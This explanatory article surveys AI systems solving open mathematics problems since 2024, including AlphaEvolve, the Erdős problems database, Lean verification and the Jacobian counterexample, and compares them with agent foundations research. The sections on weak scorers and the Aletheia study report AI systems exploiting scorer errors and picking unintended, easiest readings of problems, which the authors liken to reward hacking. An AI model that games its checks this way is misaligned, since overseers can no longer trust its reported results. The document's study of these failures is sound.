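# Open problems solved by AI since 2024, compared with the problems of agent foundations

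## What an open problem is, and what agent foundations studies

An open problem is a question with no known published answer. Mathematics has thousands, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems have answered a growing number since 2024. The first were small questions that few people had worked on, but later ones included some that whole fields cared about. Liu recounts in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) that in November 2026 a mathematician working with the AI model Claude announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open question in mathematics.

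Agent foundations is a much smaller and younger subject. Its researchers look for precise definitions and theorems about agents, which are things that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. They want to know how an agent could reason about a world that contains it, make decisions, and stay open to correction by the people who built it. They also have a long list of open problems, but many still lack an agreed mathematical statement.

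### Kinds of answer

Proof is the most familiar way to close a problem. For example, adding each pair of numbers in the set 1, 2, 4 and multiplying the sums gives 3 × 5 × 6 = 90, which is divisible by three different primes, 2, 3 and 5. The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many different primes must divide the product for any set of *n* whole numbers, and whether that number grows faster than the logarithm of *n*. Checking sets by computer could not confirm that it does, because the claim covers sets of every size, so a general proof is needed. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found such a proof in 2026, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test of AI models on 68 open conjectures.

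A construction is an explicit object whose existence answers a question or part of it. Another Erdős problem, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The powers of two have this property. For example, selections from 1, 2, 4 and 8 give each of the sixteen totals from 0 to 15 exactly once. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest member of such a set can be, for a set with a given number of members. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also has sixteen different totals, and its largest member is 7 instead of 8. You can check this set by hand in a minute, though finding it takes some thought or searching.

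Constructions like these prove bounds, which are upper or lower limits on a quantity whose exact value nobody knows. With *n* numbers, choosing the powers of two keeps the largest member to half of 2ⁿ. Bohman later lowered the fraction to about 0.22. Erdős and Moser proved a lower bound, showing that the largest member must be at least a constant times 2ⁿ/√*n*. Better bounds narrow the range of possible values, but they settle the question only when the upper and lower bounds meet. For example, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. By August 2026 mathematicians had narrowed the answer to 5, 6 or 7.

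A counterexample disproves a conjecture, and often a single object is enough. For example, a whole number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8 and 9. One problem on Erdős's list is the conjecture that three powerful numbers never come in a row, and one such triple would disprove it. Other counterexamples consist mostly of proof. In the problem about distinct totals, Erdős conjectured that the largest member of a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. No single set can refute this, because the fraction is unspecified. GPT-6 Astra's disproof therefore shows that for every fraction ε, however small, there are arbitrarily large sets whose largest member is at most ε·2ⁿ. The current argument doesn't show how large those sets have to be.

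Some questions have no answer to find, and nobody can be sure in advance that a given open problem isn't one of them. Liu gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that can't be proved or refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics.

### The Erdős problems site

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed his questions in more than a thousand papers and many letters. He often offered prizes, from a token $10 to thousands of dollars for questions he thought hard or important. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the questions for his own use because he had trouble keeping track of which had been solved. He put a couple of hundred on a website, thinking that perhaps nobody else would use it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. By 17 October 2026 the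 collection had grown to 1,221 problems, with 576 resolved and 645 unresolved, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a web page that tracks the database.

Some of Erdős's problems were unclear, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. In August 2025 he added a comment section, and a community of professionals, students and hobbyists formed around it. Volunteers point him to references, correct errors and suggest new problems, and Bloom credits them on the relevant problem's page.

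The volunteers also help maintain the status labels, which include more than "open" and "solved". An open problem is "falsifiable" if a finite counterexample could refute it, and "verifiable" if a finite example could prove it. "Decidable" means that only a finite calculation remains, and "independent" means that the usual axioms cannot settle the question. Huschenbeth, in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (2026), a forum thread among people who translate conjectures into machine-readable form, asked which of these labels should count as open. The website's colour scheme groups falsifiable and verifiable problems with the open ones. Labels can also be out of date, because a solution may be in a paper that neither Bloom nor any volunteer has seen. Bloom notes in a disclaimer on open problems that the status reflects his current belief.

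The site appealed to people with AI systems to try out because its questions are mostly short and were all in one place. Most also belong to number theory, combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging) and graph theory (the study of networks), which Quanta Magazine reports are more accessible to language models than other areas. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told the magazine that the AI companies realised the list could effectively serve as a benchmark.

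The Erdős problems vary enormously in difficulty, which is useful because even a system of modest ability can solve some of them. It also makes headlines misleading, because a tally of solved problems means little unless one knows which problems they were. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, who maintains the database with Bloom, puts the spread at several orders of magnitude, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. He adds that many of the easier problems never received serious study, so a problem may have stayed open for fifty years without anyone trying hard to solve it. Bloom has criticised the use of his full list as a benchmark for much the same reason. For *FrontierMath Erdős* he chose the open problems he judged most difficult and interesting, and by 29 October 2026 people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, according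 to Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test.

### What Lean checks

In the Quanta article, Bloom complains about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, solves part of this problem. The author writes the definitions, the claim and the argument in Lean, and Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts the result only if every step follows from the axioms and what came before. The check is the same whether a human or an AI wrote the proof. Most users build on Mathlib, a shared library that, as Liu notes, covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a good deal of graduate mathematics.

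Someone could still cheat by assuming the desired result as an extra axiom, or by changing a definition so that the claim becomes trivial. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore also run every submission through a program called Comparator. It checks that the theorem matches their trusted copy exactly and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and it uses the kernel to recheck the whole proof from scratch.

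None of this helps if the trusted copy of the formal statement is wrong. A formal statement is a problem translated into a language such as Lean, and the translation can contain mistakes. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 within the natural numbers gives 0, so a careless formula may assert something its author never meant and be easy to prove as a result. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey coauthored by Tao, explains that the kernel's acceptance of a proof shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. People have to judge whether the statement captures the intended problem, whether the result is new and whether it matters.

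The fault may also lie in the original question. Part of Erdős problem 741 depends on the meaning of "density", roughly the share of the whole numbers that a set takes up in the long run. That share may never settle as one counts further, so mathematicians distinguish exact density, which exists only if the share settles, from upper and lower density, the highest and lowest levels that it keeps approaching. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent run by Google DeepMind disproved the version with exact density and proved the version with upper density, while the version with lower density stayed open. Lean can certify both results, but it cannot determine which of them, if either, answers the question Erdős meant to ask.

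More basically, a conjecture can enter a test like *FrontierMath Erdős* only if it can be stated with the definitions in Mathlib, perhaps with some short additions. Questions about primes and networks can usually be stated this way.

### Agent foundations

The standard theory of rational action treats an agent like someone playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this player Alexei. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can model the entire game and never has to think about himself. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a clean theory of agents like him. It considers every environment a computer program could generate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows what ideal play would be. The paper's other character, Emmy, is part of the world she acts on. She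 is smaller than that world and cannot model it in full. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can improve or damage herself. And since she only ever takes one action, it is hard to say what it means for that action to be better than the ones she did not take. Researchers in agent foundations want to understand agents like Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei.

Agent foundations took shape at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of advanced AI. Some of the field's problems go back to the early 2010s. Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote their survey at MIRI, trace one of their central puzzles to Benja Fallenstein in 2013 and cite Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) on agents that accept correction. They first released the survey in 2018, followed with a lightly rewritten academic version in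 early 2019, and substantially revised every version in August 2020. The work has since spread beyond MIRI. GreaterWrong's *Agent Foundations*, an index of online posts, lists a fellowship programme called Dovetail and events at Carnegie Mellon University for 2025 and 2026, along with an August 2024 post in which Demski announces that he is leaving MIRI.

Demski and Garrabrant split the subject into four questions but warn that these are really parts of one problem. Decision theory is about what it means to choose well from inside the world. The textbook method is to score every available action and take the one with the highest score, written arg max *f*(*a*), but this requires a function *f* from actions to outcomes, which Emmy does not have. Embedded world-models concerns how an agent can form useful beliefs about a world too large to fit inside it, when the true description of that world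 is not among the hypotheses it can consider. Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a more intelligent agent, or becomes one, and needs some reason to trust that this successor will keep to the original goals and allow corrections. Subsystem alignment is about conflict within an agent. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might set up a part of itself to make money, and that part might then propose plans that make money and wreck the world.

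### The question of transfer

Little in that list resembles an Erdős problem. Erdős asked about sets, primes and points in the plane, which mathematicians had defined long before. Demski and Garrabrant are often asking for the definitions themselves. Lean has nothing to check until someone supplies a definition, and even then there is the question of whether the definition captures the informal idea.

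Solving stated problems is only part of mathematical research. Liu divides research into six stages (discovery, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application), and the AI systems in the *Notes* address only the second and third. Adamczewski and Bloom likewise stress that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. Agent foundations does have theorems, so a researcher with a candidate definition might still learn a good deal from a machine that can quickly work out what follows from it. Liu expects the techniques behind the mathematical results to work for other long research tasks, for instance in theoretical physics, but considers it unclear whether skill in one area of mathematics carries over even to another. It is even less clear how much of AI's success with stated mathematical problems carries over to agent foundations, where much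 of the difficulty lies in stating the problems.

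## Searching for constructions and counterexamples that a program can check

Problems that require a construction, such as a set of points or an algorithm, were among the first open problems on which language models made progress. A construction can be very hard to find but take a computer only seconds to check. A system whose guesses are mostly bad can therefore succeed if it makes many guesses and a program discards the failures.

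### The search loop

Suppose you want a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles and no loops of four links. The standard approach is local search. The computer starts from a random network, adds or removes a link, and keeps the change if the score rises, where the score is the number of links minus a penalty for every forbidden triangle or loop. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, use this example to introduce AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that applies the same idea to programs that generate networks. It works like this:

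1. A person writes the scorer and a few simple starting programs.
2. A language model receives some of the better programs so far, along with any advice from the person, and writes modified versions.
3. The computer runs each new program, which outputs a candidate, such as a network.
4. The scorer gives the candidate a number.
5. The programs with the best scores go into the next round, which starts again at step 2.

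Asking a language model for a program takes far more computation than adding a link to a network, so this kind of search often tests thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. Georgiev and colleagues argue that it can still work better because many of the best mathematical objects have short descriptions. In the example, a short program generates the best network, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, while the many mediocre networks on which local search gets stuck may have no such program.

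When candidates can be scored quickly, ordinary local search can still do better by testing far more of them, so the team mostly used a variant called search mode, in which each program is itself a search method. The program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then lead to a search that tests millions of candidates with little computation.

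### Cap sets

Google DeepMind published FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, in December 2023. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), it produced one of the first results on an open problem to come from a language model. The problem was how large a cap set can be. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, in a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. For example, (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) form a line, and so do (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0), although this second line wraps around the edge of the grid.

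In two dimensions the grid has nine points. Suppose a program proposes (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The scorer tests the four possible triples, whose sums are (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). None of these sums has a multiple of 3 in both coordinates, so the set passes with a score of 4. If the next program adds (2,2), the scorer detects the line through (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) and rejects the set. Adding any of the other four unused points also completes a line, so the original set can't grow. Checking all 126 sets of five points in the grid shows that none of them passes.

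In eight dimensions the grid has 3⁸ = 6,561 points, too many for anyone to check every set. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Any two points have exactly one third point that completes a line, so the scorer can easily confirm the result by going through all 130,816 pairs and checking that the set never contains the third point. This proves that the largest cap set in dimension 8 has at least 512 points, but it leaves open whether 513 is possible.

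### AlphaEvolve's first records

FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 10 or 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. It can also spend hours scoring one candidate, whereas FunSearch's scoring had to finish within about 20 minutes on a single processor. Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve improves with larger language models.

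One of the records Google DeepMind announced with AlphaEvolve in 2025 is for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice handles the 4×4 case with 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. The candidate here is a list of formulas, which anyone can check by expanding them and comparing the result with the ordinary product.

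Another record concerns the kissing number, the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. In the plane, six coins fit around a seventh. In eleven dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Its programs output a fixed number of directions, and the scorer placed a sphere in each direction, touching the central one. Two unit spheres overlap if their centres are less than 2 apart, so each pair at a smaller distance *d* added a penalty of 2 − *d*. A valid arrangement has a total penalty of zero. This scorer is more useful than one that only accepts or rejects, because the penalty shows how close a failed attempt came.

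Computers round numbers, so the total penalty may get extremely close to zero without reaching it. Georgiev and colleagues explain that once it is below about 10⁻²⁰, simple mathematical results are enough to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. The best proved upper bound in eleven dimensions is 868, which leaves a wide gap. The team had no way of using AlphaEvolve to lower that bound.

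### The test on 67 problems

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, including some already solved, to see whether it would rediscover the answers. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other 8, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. The improvements were small. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while his team needed a day or two and had no expertise in many of the fields.

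The paper reports every problem the team tried, including those it tried only briefly. This makes its tally more informative than most, as Tao describes AI's record in mathematics as scattered successes among many unreported failures. But the team mostly chose problems about bounding some quantity, which suit AlphaEvolve, so the success rate is weak evidence about open problems in general.

Advice from people made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. One problem is to find small sets of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*. AlphaEvolve couldn't beat the record until the team gave it code for a classical construction, after which it lowered the relevant constant from 2.6571 to 2.6390. Another problem is to leave as many points as possible out of a Nikodym set, which is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose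 other points all belong to the set. In a grid of *q*² points, AlphaEvolve at first left out only about *q* log *q*. When the team told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, but not how, it immediately found much better sets and eventually matched that figure.

In several other cases the team hoped to disprove a conjecture but found no counterexample. Sidorenko's conjecture is an inequality about how often a small network of a certain type appears inside a large one. The team searched for a violation using the smallest network for which the conjecture is still open, and penalised candidates that were close to the trivial case, but found none. Searches for counterexamples to Crouzeix's conjecture about matrices and to several relatives of Sendov's conjecture about polynomials also failed. These results are hard to interpret, because the conjectures may be true.

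The shortfalls are clearer on problems with known answers. For example, the best constant in the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is (11 + √61)/12, or about 1.5675. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 without help and about 1.533 with hints from the literature.

### Weak scorers

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried went wrong because of the scorer. The goal was to find how large the overlap between a function and its shifted copies can be kept across a range of shifts. The scorer estimated the overlap integral numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function on which the estimate was badly wrong, and it got impossibly high scores. Mathematicians had already proved an upper bound of 0.411, so a false record is easy to spot here, but it could pass for a discovery on a problem with no proved bound.

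The same thing can happen when a scorer tests a condition only at selected points. If a function must never be negative but the scorer checks it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, a function that is negative only between those points will pass. The team also had trouble when the scoring relied on answers from a cheap language model. The loop keeps whatever scores well, so none of this requires intent to deceive.

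The usual fix is to narrow the search or make the scorer more exact. For several related problems, the team allowed only step functions with steps of a fixed size, which leave less room for errors in the integration. For another, they used a fast scorer that worked with rounded numbers and a slower one that used exact fractions. Both fixes require someone to understand the problem well enough to know where the scorer could go wrong.

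Sometimes a surprising score reveals a mistake by the researchers instead. One problem concerns an inequality between the zeros of a polynomial and the zeros of its derivative, with two adjustable constants. The team believed they knew which pairs of constants made the inequality true and asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the others. It ruled out fewer pairs than they expected. When they examined its polynomials, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of their assumption that the zeros add up to zero. They then conjectured two sharper inequalities, and another mathematician, Tang, proved both after the paper's first release.

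### What people did with the results

Several of AlphaEvolve's records have already been beaten. On one problem about functions, the published lower bound was 0.88922, and a quick AlphaEvolve run raised it to 0.8962. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.901564 with gradient-based methods, which follow the direction of steepest improvement. The AlphaEvolve team then ran the system for several more hours. It also found gradient-based methods, combined them with other tricks and reached 0.961, using a step function with 50,000 parts. The team believes that more parts would raise the bound further.

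A complicated construction can also help a mathematician find a simpler and better one. AlphaEvolve's Nikodym sets in three dimensions used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, had difficulty analysing them. The team simplified the idea by hand and obtained sets better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record.

In October 2025 the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg asked Wagner to run AlphaEvolve on a question about ways of shuffling cards. According to Quanta Magazine, the system wrote about 50 lines of code, which Ellenberg realised could be reduced to about five when the number of cards was a power of two. He and his colleagues worked out that the program was building enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which they had not asked for and the scoring did not reward. The cubes lay inside a structure that mathematicians had studied for 50 years.

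### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 a language model helped disprove a far more famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture. It concerns polynomial maps, which take a point such as (*x*, *y*, *z*) to another point whose coordinates are polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z*. All the numbers may be complex. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map has an inverse near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the map has an inverse on the whole space, also made of polynomials.

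With one variable this is easy to prove, because the determinant is the derivative, and a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative has the form *ax* + *b*. With two variables, for example, the map that takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²) has determinant 1, and its inverse takes (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²).

Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the question in 1939, although the same statement had already appeared in an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus, according to *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution* (2026). On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. Its three components are:

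*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map can't have an inverse if it sends two different points to the same place. The point (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), because every term except *z* vanishes. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* equal −1/2. The first component is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. So this point also goes to (−1/4, 0, 0), as does (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

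The other half of the check is computing the determinant from nine derivatives. When it is multiplied out, all the terms containing *x*, *y* or *z* cancel, leaving −2. Within two days, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had verified the map in Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains that the map also gives counterexamples in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates and leave them unchanged. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, which Liu notes is the case experts mostly care about.

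### Blumberg's reaction

The mathematician Andrew Blumberg told Mashable that the counterexample was a significant achievement but hadn't changed his view of what AI can and can't do, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*. He distinguished proving a statement from finding a single object that refutes one. He said the object "tells us essentially nothing" except that there are a lot of polynomials, which are hard for people to check but not for machines. He would have expected AI to be able to do exactly this kind of thing.

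However, a machine probably could not have found this map by trying polynomials one at a time. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Tao points out that the Jacobian determinant of a map of degree seven can have degree up to 18. For it to be constant, 1,329 coefficients would have to be zero, and a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Either some structure must have guided the search, or the search must have been lucky.

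Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, thought it "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example. He then looked for a route that needed no AI, which he describes in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026). If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its components can be a product of simpler polynomials. A map with constant determinant and a component that factors would therefore be a counterexample. He took *x* + *x*²*y* + *x*³*z* as one component, since it equals *x*(1 + *xy* + *x*²*z*), and gave the other two a simple form. At each step he made the simplest choice that removed unwanted terms from the determinant. This left three unknown numbers, and solving for them gave Alpöge's map, apart from a rescaling of the variables.

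This partly supports Blumberg, because the counterexample needs only elementary algebra and a good starting point. But van den Essen chose that starting point after seeing the answer, and specialists had missed it for decades. An AI did the hard part, which was finding the right combination of simple steps.

Within days of the counterexample, mathematicians had a geometric explanation for it, which makes Blumberg's remark that it tells us almost nothing seem less convincing. Tao's post explains it using the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. If the cubic changes slightly, one can still keep track of which factor is which, so the map has an inverse locally but not globally. Surprisingly, a suitable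 slice of the space of pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. People worked this out afterward, and the formula alone doesn't reveal it.

The construction also led to many others. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, gives examples in which a typical point of the target comes from four, five, six, ten or twelve points, and he checked all the identities in exact fractions. For *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026), the author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might have a small counterexample. The model produced one with four variables without further human help, and Claude Fable 5 then found one with three. As with the Nikodym sets, the model started with good evidence that there was something to find.

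### What the method needs

This method requires an answer that fits on a page or in a file and a scorer that people can trust, which rules out problems whose answer would be a definition. A score that improves gradually also helps, and Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes did poorly without one. They also judged it a poor choice for problems that need a deep new idea, and thought it was best at constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to assemble. By van den Essen's account, the Jacobian counterexample was also a construction of this kind.

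Even a perfect scorer can usually settle a question in only one direction. In August 2026 Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Claude, announced new Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Liu reports that the new matrices cover all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which nobody had found one, the smallest being 668. A computer can confirm the matrix of size 668 by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. But the Hadamard conjecture states that such a matrix exists for every multiple of 4, and twelve more examples can't prove that. Similarly, if the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture is true, a search for a counterexample will never end.

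A construction that has to work for infinitely many cases still needs a proof. The team asked AlphaEvolve for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in grids whose side is a prime number *p*. The scorer could test a recipe on many primes but not on all of them. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found a recipe for sets of size *p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8, valid whenever *p* leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think wrote a proof, and AlphaProof, another Google system, translated it into Lean. In four dimensions the proof involved elliptic curves, which AlphaProof could not handle, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 also rests on a construction that needed a long proof.

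## Erdős problems whose solutions were already in print

Some of the Erdős problems that AI systems have closed already had published solutions. Locating or reproducing such a solution is a literature find. These finds save mathematicians wasted effort, but people have often mistaken them for discoveries.

### The October 2025 claim

In the best-known case, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was trying out ChatGPT to check the literature. He typed in an Erdős problem and "it just told me there was a reference", he told Scientific American. Sawhney contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone on leave to work for OpenAI. Together they used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

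In mid-October Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had only found published solutions that he didn't know about.

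Part of the trouble was that people took "found a solution" to mean that the model had come up with an original one, as the AI critic Gary Marcus notes in *Erdosgate*. The Decoder reports that the researchers admitted their mistake, that most of the posts disappeared, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that GPT-5 had simply scraped the answers off the internet. This slightly understates what GPT-5 did, since Bloom and his volunteers had missed those answers.

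Sawhney and Sellke later gave a more careful account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They describe the ten results as previously published solutions that the model found, and list partial progress in the literature on ten other problems, not 11. At the end of that month, 685 of the 1,105 problems on the site were still labeled "open".

### How a solution goes missing

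A published solution is easy to miss when its author used different terms from the person who asked the question. In Problem 1089, Erdős asked how many points you need in *d*-dimensional space to guarantee at least *n* different distances between them. In the plane, three points can all be equally far apart, as the corners of an equilateral triangle are, but four cannot, so you need four points to guarantee two distances. In *d* dimensions, at most *d* + 1 points can be equally far apart, so you need *d* + 2. Erdős wanted an estimate for every *n*, and asked in particular whether the number of points divided by *d*ⁿ⁻¹ approaches a limit as *d* grows.

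Other mathematicians study how large an *s*-distance set can be, meaning a set of points with at most *s* different distances between them. This is equivalent to Erdős's question, because the largest set with at most *n* − 1 distances has exactly one point fewer than the number he asked for. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that a remark in a 1981 paper on *s*-distance sets by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai settles the problem, though the Bannais don't seem to have realised that they were answering Erdős. The limit exists and equals 1/(*n* − 1)!.

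The solution to Problem 397 was already in print in a more unusual place. The problem concerns the central binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose half of an even number of objects. For instance, there are 6 ways to choose 2 objects from 4, and 20 ways to choose 3 from 6. The question is whether two products of different coefficients are equal in only finitely many cases. Aletheia, a research agent built by Google DeepMind, found a formula that gives infinitely many. In the smallest case, the coefficients for 3 from 6, 4 from 8 and 50 from 100 have the same product as those for 2 from 4, 6 from 12 and 49 from 98.

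GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, later produced the same counterexample. People discovered only afterwards that the problem was a variant of one from a 2012 exam for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One commenter calls it "too easy" on the forum that records the exam.

Problem 333 is whether, for any sufficiently sparse set of whole numbers, there is an even sparser set whose members, added in pairs, produce every number in the first. The problem appeared in print in 1980, but a theorem that Erdős and Donald Newman published in 1977 already implied that the answer is no. The theorem is about finite sets, so one has to combine infinitely many of them to get a counterexample. A few months after the October episode, people on social media briefly celebrated GPT-5.2 Pro for solving the problem, until the Aletheia team pointed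 out the 1977 paper.

### Tao's categories

To keep track of such cases, Terence Tao set up a community wiki on AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Jiang and colleagues summarise its main categories as of July 2026:

- **AI standalone:** people played no significant part, and nobody has identified comparable published work. There were about 60 entries.
- **AI alongside literature:** people played no significant part, but someone found comparable work afterwards. There were about 25.
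- **AI building on literature:** people played no significant part, and the comparable work was known beforehand. There were nearly 40.
- **Human–AI collaboration:** people played a significant part, whatever the state of the literature. There were more than 110.

A result stays in the first category only until someone finds an earlier solution. Problem 281 moved to the second category when an earlier solution turned up in the literature. The two proofs are different, which is evidence that the AI didn't copy the old one. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the earlier solution but still include 281 in their table of new autonomous results, so even careful people can classify the same case differently.

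### The Aletheia study

Like the AlphaEvolve team, the researchers who tested Aletheia also reported their failures. They tried every problem labelled "open" at the time. Aletheia has three parts: one writes a solution, another looks for mistakes, and a third revises it. The cycle continues until the checking part approves a solution or the attempts run out (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*). All three parts work in ordinary language, not Lean.

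Between 2 and 9 December 2025 the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems, and for 212 of them it returned an answer that it judged potentially correct. Mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the relevant areas then discarded bad answers quickly, leaving 27 for a smaller group of experts. The experts asked outside specialists for help when a solution was right but might not be new. This is how the 212 answers turned out:

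| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Solution located in the literature | 5 |
| Correct solution, with an earlier one found afterwards | 4 |
| New solution to part of a problem | 2 |
| New solution to a whole problem | 2 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 answers the team could grade, 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős meant, and only four of the 13 seemed to be both new and the AI's own work.

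Some of the 50 unintended readings arose because the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. More often, a technical term had two valid meanings, and Aletheia, which hadn't received the site's list of conventions, used the wrong one. Aletheia also tended to choose whichever reading was easiest to answer, even when an expert would see at once that Erdős couldn't have meant it. Feng and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high score without doing the intended task. AlphaEvolve did much the same when it exploited errors in its scorers.

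Even a hard problem can be misstated. Problem 75 is about an infinite network that needs ℵ₁ colours, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable infinity. Aletheia answered it correctly using a theorem Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The website had copied the question accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but outside experts told the team that Erdős's wording was flawed. It should also have required the network to have only ℵ₁ points. The team left the result out of the 13.

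The team's experts judged that none of the four new solutions would be enough for a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises, given what was already in print. The solution to problem 652 follows directly from a theorem that János Pach and Micha Sharir published in 1998. Aletheia instead cited a 1992 result by the same pair, which the team couldn't find, and got the exponents wrong. Problem 1051 is the most interesting of the four.

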